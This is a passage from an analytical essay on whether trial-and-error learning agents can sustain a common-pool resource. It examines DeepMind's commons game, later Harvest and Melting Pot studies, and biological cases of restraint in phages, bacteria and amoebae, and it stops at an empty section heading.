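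In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents fire the beam, to give it a chance to exclude the others. It learned to hold a territory, patrolling a smaller part of the map than the others used and driving them out with the beam. It generally kept the apple stock there healthy and collected more apples than the other agents, which generally exhausted the rest of the map. The pattern appeared across runs from different random starting points.

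This is stronger evidence of learned restraint than the recovery on the open map. The armed agent could have stripped its territory but left enough apples for regrowth, because it would be able to pick the new apples later. It in effect turned part of a common-pool resource into private property, without a law, an agreement, or a concept of ownership. The other eleven agents used the same learning method but could not keep anyone out, and they ruined most of the map.

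Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and changed the map to make it easier or harder for agents to keep others out. On one map, walls divided the orchard into four regions, each with a single entrance that an agent could guard. A second map had the same walls, but apples grew closer together in the top left region, so they regrew faster there. A third gave each region two extra entrances, and a fourth had no interior walls. Harvests were more unequal on maps where exclusion was easier.

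They also picked the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes on each map and followed its later rewards. Choosing an agent this way guarantees an early lead, so only whether the lead lasts is informative. With single entrances and equal regions, the lead eventually disappeared. On the map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, being first brought no advantage. Similar learners can therefore end up with very different shares because one learned to guard an entrance before the others.

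The results reported for these maps cover equality and individual rewards, so they show who gained from the walls but not whether the stock lasted longer behind them. The main evidence for the claim that privately held areas are easier to sustain comes from the agent that had the only beam.

### A dilemma about firing

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to examine whether the amount of conflict that results when all agents can fire the beam is good for them. The diagram reduces the game to a single choice between two policies (complete ways of behaving), one that uses the beam and one that doesn't. It shows the average return from each policy for every possible split of the twelve agents between the two.

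After 3,000 episodes of training, agents that fired earned more than agents that didn't, however many others were firing, so everyone firing was the Nash equilibrium. But the average return across all twelve agents was highest when seven held their fire (one reviewer thought the peak looked closer to six). Any agent that held its fire could still earn more by firing.

The incentives had changed during training. After 500 episodes, replacing an agent that fired with one that didn't lowered the returns of all the others. By episode 3,000, the effect depended on how many agents fired. When more than five already didn't, the same replacement raised the returns of the agents still firing and lowered the returns of those that weren't. A plausible reason is that the agents still firing had one fewer opponent who could hit them, while those that weren't had another competitor and less relief from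 overharvesting.

So the agents escaped a dilemma about picking apples but entered one about shooting each other. Joel Leibo, joint lead author of the 2017 paper, later described such sequences as typical. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue that once a group resolves one social dilemma, another appears elsewhere. Their main example is the problem Ostrom discussed under monitoring, that everyone would rather someone else did the work of punishing. In the commons game, by contrast, agents fire too much, because an agent that fires can take the apples its rival would have picked.

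This partly explains who will do the enforcing, since no agent has to be public-spirited. But firing the beam isn't quite enforcement. A fisher in Alanya who objects to an intruder is defending a turn that everybody recognises, whereas an agent in the commons game gains by removing a rival whether or not that rival has been stripping patches. The agent also could not recognise a repeat offender.

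### From the simulation to the conclusion

The closing argument of Perolat and colleagues is short and runs roughly as follows:

1. Scholars usually explain people's success with common-pool resources by rational negotiation. People bargain, build consensus, think about each other's thoughts and appeal to officials.
2. The simulated agents can do none of these things.
3. Groups of these agents nevertheless sometimes resolve the problem.
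4. Nonhuman organisms also solve such problems.
5. Therefore trial-and-error learning, without advanced cognition, "may sometimes be sufficient" for effective appropriation.

They add that the pattern of success and failure across versions of the game offers insights that seem to apply to people. The version they submitted for review also suggested that the interplay between simple adaptation and the structure of the resource might matter more to success than researchers had appreciated. A reviewer doubted that it made sense to connect the model to human cognition, and thought any behavioural economist working on the problem would already consider both factors. The published paper omits the suggestion and ends on the first, weaker claim.

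The second premise is secure because Q-learning doesn't involve bargaining or inferring another agent's intentions, and the agents have no way to propose a rule. The fourth premise gives less support than it appears to, because the biology review it relies on is mostly about natural selection, not learning.

The third premise depends on what the agents had to work with. The simulation gives them a beam that reliably removes a rival, takes little time to use and carries no special penalty for the agent that fires it, whereas real users have to find their own means of exclusion. A fisher may be able to chase off a stranger without help, but a fence that others respect or a licence that the police enforce depends on other people and often on rules. So the simulation supports the claim that learning can be enough where individuals can exclude each other with little effort or risk. The run without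 the beam suggests that learning often won't be enough where they can't. This restriction doesn't refute the modest conclusion that learning can be enough, but it limits how many fisheries and aquifers that conclusion could cover.

Leibo and colleagues write that an individual who innovates alone cannot escape the tragedy of the commons. A solution has to change the behaviour of a critical fraction of the users, and an institution is one way to do this. They define an institution as a system of rules, norms or beliefs, and see "hints of emergent institutions" in several simulations, including the commons game. On this reading, learning would work by producing a simple institution rather than making institutions unnecessary. Whether routine firing counts as an institution depends on the definition. It fails Ostrom's test for a rule, since the agents don't know of any rule or expect others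 to enforce one. It is closer to Knight's idea of rules that form as weaker parties learn to expect defeat, although an agent without memory can hold such an expectation only as a habit of avoiding certain places or situations.

### Did the agents solve the problem?

If solving the problem means that the resource lasts, the mature agents on the open map succeeded. They kept the stock alive through the whole episode, whereas earlier in training they had exhausted it about halfway through. No designer programmed this change in the group's behavior.

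The size of the harvest is less impressive. Over thousands of episodes, learning first cut it by more than half, then raised it to only slightly above its level under random play. Random play is an odd standard for success, since random agents preserved the orchard by being bad at harvesting. A better standard would be the harvest of twelve agents trained to maximise the group's total, but Perolat and colleagues don't report it. The Schelling diagram indicates that the group could have collected more if some agents had held their fire. In Rankin and colleagues' terms, the agents seem to have turned a collapsing tragedy into a component tragedy.

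How much each agent harvested depended on which agents could keep others out. The agent with the only beam did well while the other eleven ruined most of the map. On the walled maps, harvests became more unequal as regions became easier to guard. People who care mainly about the stock might welcome the walls, but those who care about equal access would have reason to object.

The recovery depended on the agents becoming less peaceful. The mature phase resembles Hardin's pasture in the centuries when war and disease kept numbers down, except that the agents learned to fight in response to scarcity. Conflict also does unusually little harm in the game. An agent that has been hit returns unharmed after 25 steps, whereas fishers who fight over a good spot can lose nets, boats or lives. Counting apples would not measure any of those losses.

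## The view that evolution and ecology do the work in other species

Perolat and colleagues cite one source for their remark that nonhuman organisms also solve common-pool problems, the 2007 review by Rankin and colleagues. The review starts from a puzzle that the institutional view leaves open, which is how bacteria and plants avoid ruin if people do so by negotiating and punishing. Rankin and colleagues find it striking that organisms with little ability to think or communicate frequently manage to. But they draw almost the opposite lesson for people from the one Perolat and colleagues draw. They argue that solutions to human tragedies should be within reach because people can communicate and look ahead, and they recommend the coercion by mutual agreement that Hardin proposed.

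The review's explanations include natural selection and ecology, particularly how crowding and scarcity change what an organism gains from a behaviour. Whether these cases support the claim about learners depends on how the restraint arises.

### Ways out of a tragedy

Rankin and colleagues warn that some apparently resolved tragedies will turn out never to have been dilemmas. For example, a meerkat that stands guard while the others forage would gain nothing by shirking if watching for predators also makes the guard safer, even though it appears to be making a sacrifice.

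An animal can also reach what the review calls diminishing returns before it uses up the resource. If it keeps enlarging its territory, it eventually can't travel fast enough to collect all the food there, so it gains little by pushing its neighbours back further.

Population density can have a similar effect. When conflict reduces the number of individuals, the survivors meet fewer rivals, and behaviour that benefited them in a crowd may no longer do so. A possible example is bacteria that produce less bacteriocin, a toxin that kills competing bacteria, when few other cells are around. In the commons game, a shortage of apples had the opposite effect, since it led the agents to start firing.

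Kinship, by contrast, can favour restraint that leaves the individual worse off. In the orchard with twelve users, someone who takes an apple gains 0.75, while the other eleven lose 2.75 between them. If the tendency to take apples were inherited, some of that loss would fall on relatives who carry the same gene. The tendency would spread only if 0.75 were more than 2.75*r*, where *r* is the relatedness between the users, so *r* would have to be below about 0.27. Selection would therefore favour taking the apple among twelve half-siblings (*r* = 0.25) but leaving it among twelve full siblings (*r* = 0.5).

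The siblings don't have to recognise each other, because neighbours will tend to be relatives if offspring stay near their parents. But the siblings must compete mainly with outsiders for a place in the next generation. If they compete only with each other, the apples one sibling leaves for the rest make its rivals stronger.

Coercion can also prevent a tragedy. In many colonies of social insects, workers can lay their own eggs, but other workers regularly eat them, so a worker gains little by neglecting the colony to reproduce. Ostrom's puzzle about who will take on the burden of punishing applies here too. Rankin and colleagues think punishment is easiest to explain when the punisher loses nothing by it, as with eating an egg, or when it brings the punisher more cooperation from others.

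### Viruses that spare their hosts

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, offer one of the closest biological matches to a fishery. The bacteria are a stock that grows back, and a phage population that kills them too fast has nothing left to infect. In *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (2010), Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues kept the phage T4 and its host *E. coli* in many small populations connected by migration. Migrants could reach only nearby populations in one treatment and any population in the other.

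Unrestricted migration favoured "rapacious" phages, which entered and left their hosts quickly but produced fewer offspring overall because they soon wiped out the local bacteria. Restricted migration favoured "prudent" phages, which were less infectious and did less damage. (Biologists use such words, like "cheat" and "cooperator", for the effects of a trait, and don't mean that a virus has intentions.)

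According to the review *Social Bacteriophages*, rapacious phages outcompete prudent ones wherever the two meet, because they reach more of the bacteria first, but a population of rapacious phages soon runs out of hosts, while a prudent one lasts longer and does better over time. When migrants travel only a short way, phages live mostly among their own kind, so the rapacious ones use up their own hosts. Rapacious phages keep reaching prudent populations and displacing them if migrants can go anywhere.

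Eshelman and colleagues also traced the difference to mutations in one gene, which made phages more virulent and were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive. These mutants were more common under unrestricted migration. The restraint in this experiment was therefore inherited rather than learned.

Local migration is not always enough for restraint to evolve. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011) worked with three strains of *E. coli*: one that produced toxins, one that was sensitive to them, and one that was resistant. The producer killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the producer. Fast growth is therefore risky for the resistant strain. If it displaces too many producers, the sensitive bacteria spread and displace the resistant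 ones.

The researchers grew the bacteria in 96-well plates, and every 12 hours they diluted each well and moved some cells between wells. They ran five replicates of each of three treatments, then tested how well the evolved resistant bacteria competed against their ancestor. The resistant strain was least competitive when migration was local and all three strains were present, which suggests that it had evolved slower growth. It was more competitive when cells could migrate to any well, and also when it lived alone with local migration. So restraint required both neighbours of the same kind and competitors that made overgrowth a disadvantage.

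Local structure can also favour the opposite trait, fast killing. Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017), in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, point out that local structure selects for low transmission, which a parasite can achieve by killing its host quickly. They tested the idea with a different phage in 24 sets of 12 wells, over about 20 phage generations. Some of their phages killed faster when several infected the same cell, but spread less well to new hosts. Keeping users local therefore does not always favour restraint, even in viruses.

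### Cheats that destroy a culture

The clearest experiment on collapse is by Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*. They fed the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which it must first break down by releasing enzymes into the surrounding liquid. Any cell nearby can absorb the digested food. A mutant that doesn't make these enzymes can't grow on gelatin alone, but among normal cells it gets the food without using its own resources to make them.

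The bacteria lived in a chemostat, a stirred vessel that continuously receives fresh food while culture flows out at the same rate. The flow replaced about 12% of the volume every hour, so a strain that grew more slowly than that would gradually disappear. Two cultures of normal cells settled at a steady density and kept it for about eight days. The researchers then started four cultures in which 10% of the cells were cheats. In three, the population fell until the researchers could no longer detect it. In the fourth, it fell to about a sixth of the density of the normal cultures.

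The same laboratory had already proved that this should happen. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (Schuster, Foxall and colleagues, 2017) models cooperators and cheats that differ only in that cooperators make the enzyme, which slows their growth. Suppose it slows their growth by a fifth. To hold steady against the outflow, cheats need enough food to grow at 12% an hour. With that much food, cooperators grow at only 9.6%, so the outflow removes them faster than they can multiply. The enzyme disappears with them, and the cheats starve. The proof holds for any starting number of cheats, however small, even if the food supply or the flow varies.

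Even in the two successful all-cooperator cultures, new mutations had left 3% of the cells in one and 5% in the other unable to make the enzymes by the end of the experiment. If the model is right, those cultures might also have collapsed, given long enough, so a group can be stable simply because no cheat has appeared yet.

But results depend heavily on the setting. In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast* (2006), MacLean and Gudelj had two strains compete for glucose. The strains were genetically alike except that one used the sugar quickly and wastefully, and the other slowly and efficiently. This is much closer to overfishing than the *Pseudomonas* experiment is, because the fast strain takes sugar that the slow one would have turned into more cells. The strains coexisted or one drove out the other, depending on how the environment varied in space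 and time.

A group sometimes does better with some cheats than with none. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, concluded this from experiments and models of yeast. In the commons game, likewise, the agents' average return was highest when some of them fired and others didn't, so universal restraint is the wrong benchmark for success.

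### Enforcement as a side effect

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. The cells then gather into a structure in which some form a stalk and die, while others become spores at the top. The stalk helps spores of every strain disperse, so each strain would benefit if the others supplied the stalk.

Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, modelled how much stalk a strain should make. If a strain makes up a fraction *r* of the group and puts a fraction *x* of its cells into the stalk, its success is proportional to (1 − *x*)(1 + 12*rx*). The first factor shrinks as the strain gives up potential spores, and the second grows as the stalk improves. The 12 is the stalk's benefit relative to its cost, which the researchers estimated from groups of three strains.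 The best value of *x* is ½(1 − 1/(12*r*)), or zero if that is negative.

| Strains in equal numbers | Each strain's share of the group | Best share of cells for the stalk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 46% |
| 3 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | 5% | 0 |

These figures don't include the researchers' allowance for errors cells make in estimating how much of the group is their own strain. With or without that allowance, a group of 20 strains should build no stalk.

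When Belcher and colleagues mixed up to 20 strains, stalk investment fell as the number of strains rose, but it levelled off above zero. Even the most mixed groups built stalks, though more of these stalks fell over. In the terms used earlier, the amoebas suffered a component tragedy but avoided a collapsing one.

The researchers found the reason in how cells become spores or stalk. Cells developing into spores release substances that turn cells into stalk, and cells developing into stalk break those substances down. If too few cells start out as stalk, the substances accumulate and force some would-be spores to become stalk instead. About 29% of cells in mixed groups showed signs of switching, compared with about 4% in groups of a single strain. Adding this pressure to the model raised the share of the variation it explained from 50% to 89%.

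A further test varied the number of other strains in the group. A strain that made up 5% of a group contributed less to the stalk when a single partner made up the rest than when the group contained 20 strains. The model predicts this because a partner that makes up 95% of the group builds nearly enough stalk by itself, so there is little pressure to switch.

Belcher and colleagues argue that this enforcement is a by-product, because the strains that release most of the switching substances are the rarest in the group and benefit least from having to build stalk. The mechanism more likely evolved because it corrects mistakes in single-strain groups, where all cells share the same genetic interests. They see a parallel in the policing of insect colonies, which may have begun because workers benefited from eating eggs that weren't closely related to them.

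The amoeba example is some of the best biological support for Perolat and colleagues, because it shows that penalties can protect a group even when no one imposing them understands the group's problem. Agents that fired their beams in the commons game were likewise pursuing their own apples, and they reduced overharvesting as a side effect. But the agents had to learn their enforcement, whereas the amoeba's was already part of its development when the strains met.

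### Evolved exclusion

Sustainable use in the commons game depended mostly on exclusion, and evolutionary models show that selection can favour exclusion too. Dionisio and Gordo (2007), in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation*, start with groups in which more competitive individuals get a larger share but damage the resource for everyone. Without exclusion, competitiveness evolves to 1 − *r*. A competitiveness of 1 destroys the resource, and *r* is again an individual's relatedness to its whole group, counting itself. In a group of twelve unrelated individuals, *r* is 1/12, so competitiveness reaches 11/12 and the group keeps only a twelfth of what it could have had.

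They then add a trait that excludes others from part of the resource, so that more of the damage falls on whoever causes it. The trait spreads when *r* is less than 1 − *c*, where *c* is its cost. Twelve unrelated individuals would therefore evolve some exclusion at almost any cost below 11/12. Close relatives may not, because they already compete less and have less damage to prevent. The agents in the commons game had no relatives, so this model would predict exclusion among them.

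That model doesn't explain how owners keep thieves out. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) models an owner deciding whether to attack an intruder. Suppose a thief takes 3 units of food if unopposed and 1 if attacked, and the owner loses the equivalent of 1 unit by attacking. Attacking then leaves the owner 1 unit better off, so aggression spreads. If the thief takes 3 units either way, an owner that attacks loses an extra unit, and aggression should die out.

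Defence may not die out if thieves can tell which owners are aggressive. When owners vary, thieves that avoid the aggressive ones get into fewer fights, so caution spreads. Fewer thieves then approach aggressive owners, who lose less food, so aggression spreads too. Defence can evolve this way even if it never stops a theft in progress. Hinsch and Komdeur let thieves learn from experience which owners attack, so learning plays a role in their model, but selection still produces the caution and the aggression. Ownership in the model also requires much less than a beam that removes a rival every time, which makes exclusion more plausible outside the simulation.

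### How often selection fails

Plants show how competition can persist even when it leaves every competitor worse off. A plant alone in its soil does best to stop growing roots once any more would reduce the number of seeds it produces. With a neighbour in the same soil, extra roots also capture water and nutrients that the neighbour would have used. Each plant therefore gains by growing more roots than it otherwise would, and both end up with fewer seeds. Rankin and colleagues class this result as a component tragedy, although the soil isn't destroyed. They also list a case in which plants escaped a similar contest over height, but only because people bred crops to compete less.

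Of the 27 examples in the review's table, 14 involve a tragedy, with 12 component tragedies and two collapses. Something prevents a tragedy in the other 13, but two of those concern people and one concerns crops. The examples aren't a random sample, and some are theoretical predictions, so they can't be used to estimate how common success is in nature. Still, they don't support a word much stronger than "frequently", and a reader of the 2017 paper could easily conclude that nonhuman organisms usually succeed.

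Failures in other species are also harder to find, because populations that ruin their resource disappear sooner. Suppose that half of all new populations ruin their resource within 10 years and half last 1,000. A survey at any one time would find about 100 restrained populations for every unrestrained one, even though the two kinds arise equally often. Rankin and colleagues call it a central open question how often populations resolve these conflicts rather than drive themselves extinct.

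Laboratory methods can also hide failures. Lynn and colleagues note that microbes on a plate or in a closed flask usually grow until they have used up the food and then stop. Cheats can hold back that growth, but they won't wipe out the population. Researchers have therefore often inferred a tragedy from how well cheats compete, without seeing a collapse.

### Is selection evidence about learning?

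Most of the examples differ from the DeepMind agents' commons game in the kind of resource involved. The review classes the resource as external in only 5 of the 27 entries in its table, and in two of those the resource is females for whom males compete. Most of the rest concern what Rankin and colleagues call social goods, which exist because individuals contribute something or hold back from conflict. The enzymes of *Pseudomonas* and the stalk of the amoeba, for example, involve provision rather than appropriation. The phage experiments and the yeast competing for glucose are better comparisons with the commons game.

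More importantly, the restraint is mostly inherited. The amoeba adjusts its contribution to the other amoebae around it, but a flexible response like this can be inherited too. A strain doesn't have to try several levels of contribution and remember which worked best. Some animals can learn, but evidence from microbes can't show whether limpets, cleaner fish or chimpanzees learn to spare shared food, so those species need to be studied separately.

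A defender of Perolat and colleagues could fairly reply that natural selection is itself a kind of trial and error, with mutations as the trials, and that it finds solutions without foresight. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997), the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that a simple learning rule follows the standard equation for natural selection when each experience changes behaviour only slightly.

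The rule works as follows. A learner takes the apple with probability *p* and leaves it otherwise, with all payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it takes the apple and receives *u*, it raises *p* by *u*(1 − *p*). If it leaves the apple and receives *v*, it lowers *p* by *vp*. It takes the apple a fraction *p* of the time, so the average change is

*p* × *u*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × *vp* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*).

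Biologists call the corresponding equation for populations the replicator equation. In it, *p* is the share of a population with some inherited variant, and *u* − *v* is that variant's reproductive advantage over the alternative. A habit that brings above-average rewards becomes more frequent in a learner, just as a successful variant does in a population. A real learner follows the equation less smoothly, because chance affects which actions it tries and what they bring. Börgers and Sarin showed that this random variation shrinks as the learner adjusts in smaller steps, so that over any fixed period it almost certainly stays close to the equation. Over unlimited time the two can diverge, because a learner may by chance settle permanently on one action.

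The result links learning to selection, but it doesn't imply that learners will succeed where the microbes did. In the orchard with twelve users, taking an apple brings 0.75 more reward whatever the others do, an advantage of about 0.21 after rescaling. A learner that starts by taking half the time will therefore raise its probability of taking by about 5 percentage points, on average, after the first choice, and will keep raising it towards certainty. The equation predicts ruin for the learners, much as cheats took over in the well-stirred chemostat. The restrained phages escaped that outcome because of factors the equation omits.

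One of them is kinship. In the parallel, a single learner corresponds to a whole population, and its possible actions correspond to the variants in it. Twelve learners are like twelve separate populations that each send one member to the orchard. A restrained phage that leaves bacteria for its relatives benefits copies of its own genes. But when a learner leaves an apple for a neighbour, the neighbour's reward doesn't strengthen the learner's habit of leaving apples, even if the neighbour has learned the same habit. A designer could have the agents share rewards, but they would then no longer be independent learners.

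Selection between groups also requires many groups, some of which must fail. A phage population that kills all its bacteria dies out, and more prudent phages from nearby can replace it if bacteria return. A village that depends on a single fishing ground has no spare populations to lose. A fisher who helps ruin a fishery usually survives, and a bad season doesn't show which of the fisher's own choices caused it. In the commons game, each reset gave every agent a fresh orchard regardless of how it had behaved in the last one, so no restrained group ever replaced a greedy one.

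Diminishing returns, low-effort policing and exclusion can promote restraint even when it doesn't help relatives and no groups die out. They change what an individual gets from its own behaviour, and individuals can respond to that by learning, just as populations can by evolving. The agent with the only beam responded this way when it left apples in its territory. The nonhuman cases therefore best support the claim about learning where restraint already benefits the individual who shows it, and give it little support where restraint evolved because it helped relatives or because greedier groups died out.

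## Do learning agents still succeed when the game is changed?

In the 2017 commons game, agents stopped ruining the orchard once they learned to keep rivals away with a beam. Researchers have since rebuilt the game many times, usually under the name Harvest or Commons Harvest, with different beams, maps, growth rates and learning methods. In most of these versions, agents that learn only from their own rewards strip the orchard and don't recover. Groups do much better when the designers add something, but the additions vary widely in how much they require of the agents.

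### Self-interested learners in later versions

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced the time-out beam with a fine. A hit took 50 points from the target and 1 point from the agent that fired, but the target stayed on the map and could keep picking. Five purely self-interested agents failed to reach a sustainable harvest, plausibly because of the new beam. Firing no longer benefited an agent by removing a competitor, as it had in 2017, so the agent could gain only if the fine changed how its rival behaved later.

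In 2021 the game joined Melting Pot, a suite of tests for groups of learning agents, with three maps. The open map has no interior walls. The closed map has two rooms, each with one entrance that a single agent can guard. In the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt all three maps to run faster and trained seven agents on each with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Self-interested agents earned mean returns of 67 to 71 and left fewer than two apples on the map. Agents that shared all their rewards equally earned 338 to 420 and left about 18 to 24 apples. Self-interested agents thus earned only about a sixth to a fifth of what reward-sharing agents achieved, a benchmark the 2017 paper lacked.

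Wu and Silva stayed closer to the original, with ten DQN agents and a time-out beam. In their baseline, the average return peaked near 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50. The average step at which agents collected apples fell from about 480 to 260. Training continued past 5,000 episodes, whereas the 2017 agents had begun to recover by about episode 1,500.

| Study | Agents and learning method | Effect of the beam | Outcome for self-interested agents |
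|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12, DQN | Removes the target for a time | Collapse, then recovery |
| Hughes and colleagues | 5, actor-critic | Fines the target | No sustainable harvest |
| Guo and colleagues | 7, PPO | Sends the target to a new starting point | Orchard nearly bare |
| Caftory and colleagues | 5, DQN | Removes the target for a time | Collapse, then recovery, in one run |
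| Caftory and colleagues | 5, PPO | Removes the target for a time | Collapse, no recovery |
| Wu and Silva | 10, DQN | Removes the target for a time | Collapse, no recovery, averaged over 10 runs |

Both recoveries involved DQN and a time-out beam, but so did the failure in the last row. Caftory and colleagues suspect that PPO gets stuck because it learns only from recent play, which is all greedy once every agent has become greedy. DQN also reuses stored experience, some of it from before the collapse. That may explain their own two results, but not why Wu and Silva's agents failed. Those agents saw only five squares in each direction, while the 2017 agents saw 20 squares ahead. A short view might make it harder to hold off rivals, though nobody has shown that this caused the failure.

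The orchards also differ in how long an apple takes, on average, to grow back:

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 100 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 20 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| 5 or more | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |

A patch with one apple left recovers ten times more slowly in the 2025 version than in the original. Such settings can decide the outcome before any learning takes place. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) calculates two thresholds for the natural stock level in a simulated fishery with a given growth rate and number of boats. Above one threshold, the fish survive even when every boat fishes as hard as it can. At the other, the same effort removes all the fish in a single step. Identical learners can therefore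 look capable in the first kind of fishery and incapable in the second.

The later studies show that the 2017 recovery is fragile. As of October 2026, even DQN agents with a time-out beam recover in some versions of the game but not in others. These studies changed several features at once, so we can't tell from them which change mattered.

### Keeping rivals out

Exclusion is the easiest strategy for an agent to learn, because it only has to learn that there is more to pick when rivals are gone. The Melting Pot results suggest that this can work when the map makes exclusion easier. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), three kinds of self-interested learner earned 51, 53 and 99 on the closed map when they played with copies of themselves, while prosocial versions of the same learners earned only 17, 28 and 26. On the open map, the ranking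 depended on which unfamiliar partners they played with.

Guo and colleagues' agents also had closed rooms and a beam, but they got only 71 out of a possible 338. So some learners fail to take advantage of a defensible room.

Walls can also limit the damage without a guard. When Guo and colleagues placed one self-interested agent among cooperative ones on the open map, it badly reduced everyone else's returns because it took the last apple in patch after patch. On the closed map, it took more than one such agent to do the same harm, because an agent that had emptied one room had to find the entrance to the other before it could continue harvesting.

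### Caring about what others get

Hughes and colleagues gave some agents an aversion to inequality. An "envious" agent loses points whenever others are ahead of it, and a "guilty" one loses points whenever it is ahead. For envy, the penalty is

(α / (*N* − 1)) × (the sum of the amounts by which others are ahead),

where *N* is the number of agents and the comparison uses recent rewards, with older ones counting for less. The best results came with α = 5. With five agents, an envious one that trails a single rival by 4 points therefore loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 points. Fining that rival costs 1 point and wipes out the gap, so envy makes it worthwhile to punish whoever has just been picking fastest.

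One envious agent among five was enough to sustain the harvest, while guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty until after the overharvesting, the agents didn't learn to police each other effectively. Without the delay, envy warns the agent of the harm long before the trees are bare. The orchard survived, but the researchers call the result "grossly inefficient". Fines destroyed a huge part of what the group had gained, so the agents earned far less than the number of apples they picked would suggest.

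Guo and colleagues tested a simpler kind of concern for others, in which each agent gives away part of every reward. The more an agent gives away, the closer it comes to valuing a neighbour's apple as much as its own.

| Value of another agent's apple (own apple = 1) | Share of its own reward an agent keeps | Open map | Closed map | Partnership map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67 | 71 | 69 |
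| 0.25 | 40% | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 14% | 420 | 338 | 342 |

On the open map, agents that gave away 60% of what they picked did hardly better than purely selfish ones. The same generosity nearly tripled returns on the closed map, so walls reduce how generous a group needs to be.

The value in the left-hand column has the same role as relatedness among siblings in the orchard with twelve users, where restraint was advantageous above about 0.27. A group of learners can get the benefit that kinship gives to phages, but only if something makes them care about each other, as the designers did in these experiments.

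Aiming for equality alone isn't enough, because rewards are easy to balance when everybody has almost nothing. In another of Guo and colleagues' experiments, agents aimed for a particular balance between their own rewards and everyone else's. On the open map, agents that aimed for an even balance earned 68, individualistic agents earned 80, and fully altruistic agents earned 255.

Recent work has produced mixed results with other preferences. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents that combined altruism with fairness improved slowly but steadily, while the results of two comparison methods rose quickly and then dropped well below their peak. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) deals with the practical problem that agents may not be able to see what others earn. In Commons Harvest, its agents with a memory collected less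 than those without one. Doubling the training time barely helped most of the agents with a memory that couldn't see others' rewards, and in one setting they ended up fighting each other with beams.

Caftory and colleagues' software ranks whole episodes by how well the group did and trains a shared model to predict which actions belong to the better ones. Each agent then learns from the model's predictions instead of from the apples it eats, so it no longer decides for itself what to value. PPO agents, which never recovered on their own, escaped the collapse this way. One version of the model learned, without being programmed to, to give a low value to eating an apple with no others around it. The agents did learn restraint by trial and error, but only after the researchers had defined success for the group as a whole.

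### Reputations, taboos and models of other learners

Wu and Silva more than doubled their baseline, to over 110 apples per agent, by giving every agent a reputation. Each agent lowers its rating of a neighbour it sees eating one of the last two apples in view, and raises its rating of one that stands next to such an apple and leaves it. Firing at an agent in good standing also lowers the shooter's rating. The software averages the ratings each agent receives and adds the result, a number between −1 and 1, to that agent's reward at every step. An agent with a perfect reputation therefore earns as much from it as it would by picking an apple at every step, so it isn't surprising that agents learned to leave the last apples alone.

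When agents also shared their opinions, sustainability rose further and varied less between runs. Sharing opinions with the whole population gave the largest harvest but the least equal one. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation becomes a target for everyone and has little chance to redeem itself. Sharing only with nearby agents kept most of the gain without this drawback.

Reputation of this kind requires someone to decide what counts as bad behaviour. The same is true in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), a study of whether learners can come to enforce a rule they didn't make. The agents pick berries that grow back quickly, so there is no stock to ruin. One of the 24 kinds of berry is poisonous, but the effect appears only 100 steps later, when every further berry becomes worth 1 point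 instead of 4. In some groups, eating a poisonous berry marks the agent with a colour that the others can see.

An agent that fires at another loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked as an offender, the agent that fired receives those 35 points and ends up 15 ahead; otherwise it ends up 20 behind. Punishing therefore raises an agent's score on average only if more than four in seven of its hits land on offenders. Agents learned to punish and to avoid the forbidden berry. They learned both behaviours faster and more reliably when the game also banned a harmless berry, probably because the extra offences gave them more practice.

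This bears on Ostrom's puzzle about who will bother to enforce a rule. Agents with no concept of a rule can learn to enforce one if offenders are easy to spot and punishing them earns a reward. But the game already included the taboo, the mark that identified offenders and the reward for punishing them, all of which people in a fishing village would have to agree on.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes opponent shaping, in which a learner assumes that the other players are learning too and tries to influence what they learn. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies this method to the open map with seven agents. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that exploited the group, and did better than either ordinary PPO agents or PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards. The researchers picked the best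 of ten trained agents before testing it, so the typical result may be less impressive. Still, a group trained only to maximize its total reward is easy to exploit, and accounting for how others respond seems to offer some protection. These agents aren't independent learners, though, so their success doesn't support the claim that individual trial and error is enough.

### A fresh orchard every time

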